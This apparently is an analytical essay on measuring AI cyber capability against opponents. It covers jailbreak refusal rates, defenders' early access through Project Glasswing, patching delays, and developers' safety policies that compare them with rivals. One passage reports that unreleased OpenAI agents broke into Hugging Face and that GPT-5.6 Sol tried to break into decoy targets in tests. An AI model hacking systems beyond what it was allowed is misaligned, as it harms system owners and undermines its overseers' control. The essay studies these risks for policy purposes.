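Releasing a Critical model starts a second contest, between its safeguards and the people who want to misuse it. These people use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to help with something it should refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is also a fixed measure. The set consists of prompts that other AI models had written to get past earlier GPT models, which put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. Half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which makes the 91.5% more credible, but criminals will also use prompts that aren't in the set.

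They can also try again. If each prompt has an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tries 20 prompts has an 83% chance of getting through at least once. The real chance could be lower, because OpenAI can restrict or ban an account after repeated attempts, and other systems check the model's answers. It could also be higher, because people learn from each refusal.

OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that changed their approach during a conversation. Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts, and it did better than earlier models. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got help with writing exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four outside companies then found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. These searches are more informative about the safeguards than the 91.5% figure, but they cover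 only the period of testing. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep measuring after release, since safeguards can weaken as attackers find new ways around them.

### Acting before the defenders' results are in

The threshold was vague, but it gave OpenAI a reason to restrict Astra before anyone knew how defenders would fare against it. Without the threshold, OpenAI might have waited for results against a realistic defence, which it did not have in August. The UK government's results from Zero Energy came almost three months after Astra's release, and even that network had no active defender.

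The threshold was also useful before OpenAI knew whether Astra had reached it. OpenAI tightened its controls when it could no longer rule out Critical capability, and finished the assessment afterwards. Tightening them unnecessarily would have lost the company some weeks of work and some computing power, but the damage from doing nothing about a model as capable as it feared could have been much harder to undo.

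But OpenAI hadn't rated any model Critical at the time of the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reports that another unreleased OpenAI model was responsible. A model can therefore do real damage without meeting a threshold written for hardened targets. The break-in also depended on how the agents behaved and how well OpenAI had contained them, which a test of hacking skill doesn't measure. OpenAI later built decoy targets to test for this behaviour. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the decoys in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did.

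## Giving defenders stronger models first

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to organisations that build or protect widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a model that could find them. Five months later, OpenAI was less strict with GPT-6 Astra, limiting who could use it for advanced cyber work.

Lead time is how long defenders have a capability before attackers get it, which makes it an opponent-relative measure. A fixed test can show that a model is good at finding flaws, but not whether attackers will have a similar model next month or in two years.

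### Why a lead opens and then closes

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model how a capability spreads. A developer spends money on computing power, hardware turns the money into calculations, and algorithms turn the calculations into performance:

**performance = algorithms(hardware(spending))**

As hardware and algorithms improve, two things happen. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can afford to train a model that reaches it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders move ahead while others catch up to those spenders' earlier level.

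For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a 200-fold fall in four years, or nearly fourfold a year. If costs keep falling at a steady rate, the model implies a simple formula for the lag:

**lag in years = log(leader's budget / follower's budget) / log(yearly fall in cost)**

At the classifier's rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 21 months behind. The lag can be much shorter if the leader publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them, because the follower then doesn't have to train its own model.

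Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to protect everyone else against weaker models, for instance by finding software flaws first. This works less well if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders almost no room to stay ahead. The approach may also fail where the offence-defence balance favours attack, meaning that attack is easier than defence when both sides have similar resources. Even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

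The rating formula shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose defenders always use a model five months ahead of the attackers':

| Situation | Defender's advantage | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Models gain 50 points a month | 250 points | 19% |
| Models near a ceiling gain 10 points a month | 50 points | 43% |
| Models gain 50 points a month, but attackers have a built-in advantage of 300 | −50 points | 57% |

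The lead time is the same in all three rows, so a developer also needs to know what defenders can do with it.

### Using the gap

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the best ones. During that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

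Toner distinguishes rules aimed at the frontier from rules aimed at a fixed capability. A frontier rule can focus on the few companies with the largest computing clusters. A rule meant to keep a fixed ability out of the wrong hands, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to cover more people every year as the cost of building that ability falls. Toner writes that a high-end gaming chip can often do what required a world-class cluster only a couple of years earlier.

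A developer that restricts a model for crossing a capability threshold can delay the spread of that capability, but probably can't prevent it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise warns that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight equivalents, and evaluators can lengthen it by recognising a dangerous ability earlier, so that preparations start sooner. Many of those preparations, such as planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack, don't involve AI. Toner admits that the buffer may still be too short. There would be no buffer if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

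Differential access is a strategy for using the buffer in which developers favour defenders when deciding who gets a cyber capability and how early. They can promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, restrict riskier ones to vetted and monitored users, and limit the most dangerous to a few selected defenders.

In general, the more capable the model, the more security expertise an organisation needs before it gets access. This reduces the risk of misuse but excludes many of the organisations that are easiest to break into. A developer can partly make up for that by giving software suppliers access first, because their fixes protect all their customers. Alternatively, a government could keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' networks for them.

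### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose something close to the most restrictive option. On 7 April, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos Preview for defensive work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

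The model had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Maintainers had patched both flaws before Anthropic described them.

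An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

People disagree about how much of this required Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that the model finds flaws better than others. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* partly supports his view. In a month of hackathons, teams from nine government organisations found 407 weaknesses in public code and spent £13,000 on model fees. They concluded that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well if set up properly.

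If that is right, attackers with older models can already find many of the same flaws, and the defenders' lead is shorter than the release dates suggest. Anthropic agrees that public models can find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

### Thousands found, hundreds fixed

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

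Anthropic said serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average covers only completed patches, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched, so the true average was probably longer.

Later figures are more informative because maintainers had more time to patch. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a total of 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. Even if every patch fixed one of the first 1,596 flaws, about 61% of those flaws had no known patch after more than five months.

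Some of those early reports were probably wrong, since Anthropic sent many of them without an independent check. If one in ten was a false alarm, more than half of the real flaws would still have had no known patch. Anthropic may also have missed some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them.

Reporting is slow too. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 reviewed findings on to maintainers. The delay gives other people time to find the same flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identifies 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

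Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patches when its detailed ledger listed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers classed 51.3% that way. A count of serious flaws therefore probably overstates the danger the programme has uncovered. The number of patches for flaws that maintainers consider serious would be a better guide.

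Organisations that control their own code can move faster. The UK teams' departments fixed every critical weakness the teams found. Anthropic reports that companies using its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model.

Even these figures count only fixes developers have made. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed, and its data don't show how long installation takes.

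### When attackers catch up

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. By one measure, OpenAI had caught up already. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5, which appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview and half as many as the newer one. (Anterola and colleagues used 2 in 10.)

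When a rival catches up, the developer loses its lead, but defenders don't necessarily lose theirs, because the rival can restrict its model too. Defenders can also keep their lead when the developer releases a model to the public with safeguards. On 9 June, nine weeks after the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners received that day, but separate AI systems screen users' requests. If they detect a request related to hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

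Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. The company justified the change by citing its new safeguards. It could hardly have cited defenders' progress, because by late May maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

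The defenders' lead over Fable's users therefore lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. People outside Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. But AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

Open-weight models are a more lasting problem because users can remove their safeguards. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models in mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

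The estimate ranges from 4 to 7 months because the lag differed between tests. On short hacking tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI didn't try to get the best possible results from the open-weight models, so it may have overestimated the lag. It also cautions that the estimate doesn't predict how soon such models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large improvements.

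In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
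| Browser flaws for which the model wrote a full exploit (of 41) | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

A single figure in months for how far Kimi K3 trailed the leading models is meaningful only for a stated task and level of reliability. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 that AISI reported for Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. In writing full exploits, it had not yet matched the leading models' results.

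The effect of a given lead time also depends on how fast models improve. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model five months ahead can handle tasks about twice as long. If the doubling time fell to two and a half months, the same lead would let defenders' models handle tasks four times as long, but defenders would have no more time to install patches.

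### Covered for one month, exposed for four

Suppose defenders get a model five months before attackers have an equivalent. An organisation that needs one month to find, fix and install everything is covered, with four months to spare. One that needs nine months is exposed for four:

**months exposed = months needed to find, fix and install − lead time**

(If the result is negative, the organisation is covered.) The table shows what happens as the lead shrinks:

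| Time needed | Lead of 10 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 5 months | Lead of 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 6 months | Covered | Covered | Exposed for 1 | Exposed for 2 |
| 9 months | Covered | Exposed for 2 | Exposed for 4 | Exposed for 5 |

An organisation that needs six months would have had enough time anywhere in AISI's 2025 range of 6 to 10 months. Under the 2026 range, it could be exposed for up to two months, even if it works as fast as before.

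The table assumes that everyone starts on the first day. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including water, power and healthcare providers, on 2 June, eight weeks later. With a five-month lead, they would have had about three months left, so an organisation that needed four months would be exposed for about a month.

The sum is also too simple because it counts all flaws equally. An organisation can remove much of the risk early by fixing its most dangerous flaws first, but it may gain almost nothing from months of earlier fixes if it leaves a single critical server until last.

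### Who gets to be a defender

Anthropic gave access to organisations whose failure would do the most damage. For most of those it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to distribute scarce access, but Anthropic also expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the roughly 200 partners in June were about one in a thousand of those who will need them.

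Governments may decide differently who gets access. In mid-June, the Trump administration banned foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing fears that hostile users would bypass the safeguards. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company suspended access for everyone. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Mythos returned first to over 100 American companies and federal agencies.

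Two weeks is about a tenth of a five-month lead. The ban may have kept some attackers away from the models, but it interrupted defenders' work, and partners abroad waited longer than American ones. Nationality is also an awkward way to choose defenders when companies in many countries run the same software.

Wider access makes leaks more likely. Suppose each partner has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker use its account. Over five months, the chance of at least one leak is 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. With hundreds of thousands, a leak would be practically certain. The 0.1% is an assumption, but adding partners raises the risk at any rate above zero.

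A leaked account is still less harmful than stolen parameters, because the developer can close the account. Attackers may also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic has detected large-scale attempts to distill Claude, and when a request looks like distillation, Fable 5 passes it to a weaker model.

In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access, and security professionals can apply for the one that fits their work. This gives more defenders access without giving all of them the most dangerous abilities. It also means that lead time now varies by level, because a defender at the lowest level may have little or no lead in the abilities reserved for the highest.

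### Fixes that reveal flaws

By convention, people who find a flaw publish it after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch is released if that comes sooner. The delay gives users time to update. Once the flaw is published, attackers can learn about it long before they have a model capable of finding it.

Suppose Mythos Preview finds a flaw and the maintainer releases a patch two weeks later. The details become public about two months after the discovery. An organisation that takes nine months to install the patch is exposed to that flaw for seven months rather than the four in the table. Skilled attackers may not have to wait for the details, since they can work out the flaw from the patch.

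A programme like Glasswing could therefore leave slow organisations worse off for a while, since it adds to the number of published flaws they haven't fixed. Whether they lose overall depends on how many of those flaws attackers would have found anyway. Keeping the patches secret wouldn't help, because nobody could install them.

Anthropic acknowledges the danger of a period in which people find flaws much faster than they fix them. It has promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed. In the meantime, it recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as multi-factor authentication, stricter default settings and detailed logs. A hospital still waiting for access to a restricted model can adopt all of these.

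## Safety policies that compare a developer with its rivals

Restricting a dangerous model gives defenders less time if a rival releases an equally capable model without restrictions. Several developers have therefore written rules that refer to their rivals. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found such rules in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025, though some only imply the comparison.

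| Developer | What it compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | A rival that has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Publicly available models with weaker security | Google DeepMind may protect the model less strictly against theft |
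| Meta (February 2025) | A world without "this particular model" | The model isn't critical if the harm could happen anyway |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Tools already available, including open-weight models | The model may get a lower capability rating |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Public research and existing tools | The model crosses the threshold only if it adds a material advantage |

These policies make comparisons with rivals and other tools, but not with the defences the model will meet. Microsoft comes closest to including defences, because it also considers "societal and institutional factors" that affect whether harm occurs.

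Comparing itself with rivals can lead a developer to loosen its safeguards just as the danger grows. If a rival releases a hacking model without safeguards, defenders lose more often, but OpenAI's clause may then let the company loosen its own safeguards.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

OpenAI had no rule about rivals in its 2023 framework. It added one in April 2025, under which it may lower its safeguards only if it:

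- rigorously confirms that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards,
- judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change,
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and
- shares information to support that claim.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a critic of the change, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Fortune, 2025). The requirement to stay more protective than the rival should limit this race. If one developer cuts its safeguards and all the others follow OpenAI's rule, they can lower theirs almost to the same level but not below it. The first developer then can't use their cuts to justify further cuts under the same rule.

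But safeguards are hard to rank. A company with better filters and a company with stricter account checks could each believe it was more careful than the other. OpenAI also makes the first two judgements itself. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the framework doesn't guarantee any mitigation practices. The clause may change in OpenAI's planned revision of the framework.

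Google DeepMind introduced a broader rule in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but still warned that some mitigations do much less for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, seems to allow a narrower comparison. According to Williams and colleagues, it apparently lets a company compare its model with open models when deciding how well to protect that model from theft. They found it less clear whether the Code also allows this for safety measures, such as those that stop a model from helping criminals. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had been a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code.

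Comparing a developer with its rivals is easiest to justify when the risk is theft. A thief has little reason to steal a model's parameters if an equally capable model is free to download. The comparison is also relatively easy to check, because anyone can test the open model.

### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

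In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. This condition was easier to meet than the one in OpenAI's later clause, because Anthropic didn't have to confirm anything rigorously and the rival didn't need to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the exception, along with the general commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

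In February, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3, which no longer includes a unilateral commitment on absolute risk. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December. In it, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which no developer can achieve alone what all of them could achieve together. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

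The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Appendix A adds three promises that depend on competitors:

| Scenario | What has to be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it still has a significant lead |
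| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and to delay as needed |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

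A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. To cross it, either Anthropic's models must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must have doubled for reasons that plausibly include automation.

The last two promises compare Anthropic with its more careful rivals, whereas the old exception compared it with a less careful one. A relative rule can therefore raise standards as well as lower them. European transport regulation also has a relative rule, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art.

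Anthropic's two promises to delay don't cover every close race. Suppose three rivals are about to match its highly capable model, and two of them are careful but the third isn't. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not every competitor has strong safety measures. Neither would apply if the third rival were careful but secretive, because Anthropic wouldn't have strong evidence of that rival's safeguards. Yet a promise to delay would probably matter most in a close race with at least one careless or secretive competitor.

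Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which is weaker than a commitment.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the automated-research threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to meet the threshold. Anthropic was still evaluating what its decision implied.

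If a highly capable model is imminent, the promise about being in the lead could apply, but only with clear evidence that no competitor is close. Such evidence would be hard to find, since by one measure OpenAI matched Mythos Preview in the month it appeared.

The policy also covers decisions to continue despite high risk across the industry. If Anthropic justifies such a decision partly by its small marginal risk, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected the decision. It must also set out any benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the decision. Requiring their approval makes the argument harder to use casually, though both bodies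 are part of Anthropic's governance.

One part of Anthropic's policy does refer to an opponent. It recommends that developers of the most dangerous models protect them from theft by the strongest plausible attackers that aren't bound by a credible safety regime. The security needed therefore rises as those attackers improve. Rivals bound by such a regime wouldn't count among them.

### What a developer has to know about a rival

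Williams and colleagues argue that before a developer lowers its safeguards because of a rival, it must establish that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that copying them wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk.

Developers have trouble judging even their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. In August 2026, it reported that AI progress had sped up by less than the factor of two specified in its threshold for automated research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the full version of that report. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that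 the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that they had not.

A rival would have had much less evidence than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is reasonable, but the facts a competitor would need for the comparison are among those a company has most reason to hide. A competitor may therefore have to rely on public claims, which can be exaggerated or based on different tests.

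Safeguards are even harder to compare. Companies keep some of them secret, and a rival can't detect all of them by observing how the model behaves. Two companies can also get equally good protection from different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work.

A company that overestimates its rival's model or underestimates its rival's safeguards will wrongly conclude that it can relax its own. Competition makes both mistakes more tempting, because weaker safeguards can save time and money.

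### Does one company's restraint help?

Even with perfect information, a developer must work out what its own safeguards still achieve. OpenAI argues that its safeguards would reduce risk by less if a rival's model had none. Anthropic's earlier policy similarly called the risk Anthropic would add by lowering its safeguards "small". The argument is strongest when criminals can easily switch models.

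Suppose five companies each receive 200,000 dangerous requests a month and block 99% of them, so that 10,000 get through in total. One company then cuts its safeguards and blocks only 90%. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the other four could drop to 91%. The number of dangerous requests that get through depends on how many of the other companies' dangerous users have moved to the weakest model:

| Dangerous users who switch | Other four still block 99% | Other four block 91% |
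|---|---|---|
| None | 28,000 | 92,000 |
| Half | 64,000 | 96,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 100,000 |

If the other four companies cut their safeguards, the harm more than triples when nobody switches but stays the same when everyone does. A developer can't tell which case applies from the rival's safeguards alone.

Williams and colleagues doubt that switching is always so easy. Criminals may not know which model is the least protected, and an open-weight model can be harder to set up than a commercial chatbot. They also think a second weakly protected model would probably be of some extra use, since criminals can combine models with different strengths. One might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code.

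The argument is weaker still for accidents, because people who receive dangerous health advice from a chatbot did not seek out the least careful one. If a company with 100 million users lowers its safeguards against bad advice, those users face more risk whatever its rivals do. The risk of losing control of a model also adds up across companies. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%. With five such models, it is 4.9%.

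The argument also takes rivals' behaviour as given. Anthropic's policy relies on a version of the argument, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees with that assumption. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on others. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. If he is right, a company's restraint can reduce risk in ways that a comparison with its rivals' current safeguards would not capture. But this is his own account of Anthropic's influence, and he acknowledges that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

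Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But Anthropic has paused the general release of its new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company announced the pause on 30 November, so there has been little time to see how rivals respond. This pause is narrower than the delays in Appendix A, which also cover development.

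### A sudden fall or a slow one

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which comparisons with rivals could erode safety standards, even if every company judged its marginal risk correctly.

The fall could be sudden if one company abandons its safeguards and others follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. In the example of the five companies, the first cut raises the number of dangerous requests that get through from 10,000 to 28,000 if nobody switches, and the other companies' cuts then raise it to 92,000. The least responsible company would in effect set the standard for the industry. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

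Standards could also fall slowly. Suppose each new model adds 5% to the total risk that existed just before its release:

**total risk after n releases = starting risk × 1.05ⁿ**

| Release | Increase since the previous release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 9 | 5% | 55% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |

Ten successive increases of 5% raise the risk by 63%, not 50%, because each increase starts from a higher level. By the fifteenth release, the risk has more than doubled. Ten companies that each released one model could produce the first ten increases within a few months, and each could truthfully report that it had added only 5%.

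A company that allows an increase of up to 10% over the previous release would approve every model in the table, while one that allows up to 50% over the starting point would stop at the ninth, even though its limit looks looser.

### The best models of 2023

The starting point in that example is a frozen baseline because it stays the same as new models appear. The previous release is a moving baseline, and Anthropic's current policy uses both types.

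Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons uses a fixed baseline. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists (perhaps a few hundred people). Anthropic's example of "otherwise" is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. But when Anthropic argues that its marginal risk is small, it compares its systems with other developers' AI, so this second baseline moves whenever a rival releases something more dangerous.

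The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose AI tools double the pace of AI research, but other factors halve it. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in July to settle such cases. Progress must now be twice as fast by both comparisons, so this example wouldn't count. Anthropic made the change because the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace might stay steady.

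A frozen baseline becomes harder to test against over time. To compare a new model with the best models of 2023, testers need access to the old models, which developers may have retired, and volunteers whose skills haven't been shaped by years of using better ones. Testers could avoid some of these problems by recording how well people performed with the 2023 models and keeping the tasks secret for later use. The moving baseline is easier to test against because the latest rival model is usually available, at least to paying customers.

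A frozen baseline can also seem unfair. In the 5% example, the tenth company would be held responsible for a 63% increase even though it caused only a small part of it. Williams and colleagues compare this to a liability case in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar liability, particularly a company that introduced a safeguard against a known danger and later weakened it because a competitor had none.

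A developer can use both baselines, the moving one to show how much risk its model adds and the frozen one to show how far total risk has risen. Anthropic has made a related promise to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total.

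## Which relative measures work, and where fixed thresholds are still right

Comparing a developer's model with a rival's can't show how much harm the developer's model will do, because the comparison leaves out the defender. The other cases offer four measures that account for the opponent: head-to-head success, outcome rates, cost per success and lead time. The right one depends mostly on how quickly the two sides adapt and who can see the results.

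| Contest | Who adapts | How fast | Who sees the result | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing | Filters and readers | Filters in hours, readers over years | Mail providers, and senders once someone pays | Cost per success |
| Payment fraud | Banks and fraudsters | Months | Banks, then regulators | Outcome rate |
| Malware | Malware writers and antivirus companies | Days to weeks | Antivirus companies | Head-to-head success against a current detector |
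| High-speed trading | Rival trading firms | Months to years | The exchange | Outcome rate |
| Bargaining agents | Developers on both sides | With each new model | The marketplace, but rarely the shopper | Head-to-head share of the surplus |
| Simulated intrusions | The defender | Minutes | The evaluator | Head-to-head success against an active defender |
| GPT-6 Astra's targets | Software makers and their users | Weeks to months | OpenAI and its testers | Head-to-head success against a stated software version |
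| Early access for defenders | Maintainers and those who install their patches | Weeks to many months | Maintainers see the fixes, but nobody sees every installation | Lead time |
| Rules about rivals | Other developers | With each new model | Each developer sees only its own safeguards | None of the four |

An outcome rate is the best choice where one organisation records both the activity and the losses, as a bank or an exchange does. If nobody keeps such records, or the harm is too serious to wait for, testers have to run the contest themselves. Cost per success suits attacks that anyone can carry out and that are limited only by money, so it explains spam well. Lead time suits defences that have already been designed but take months to install.

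### From match results to a rating

Head-to-head tests produce wins and losses, and testers often want to turn these into a single rating for each competitor. Arpad Elo's method adjusts the ratings after every match:

**new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)**

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. If K is 32 and an attacker and a defender both start at 1500, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. An attacker at 1900 that beats a defender at 1500 gains only about 3 points, because its expected score was already high.

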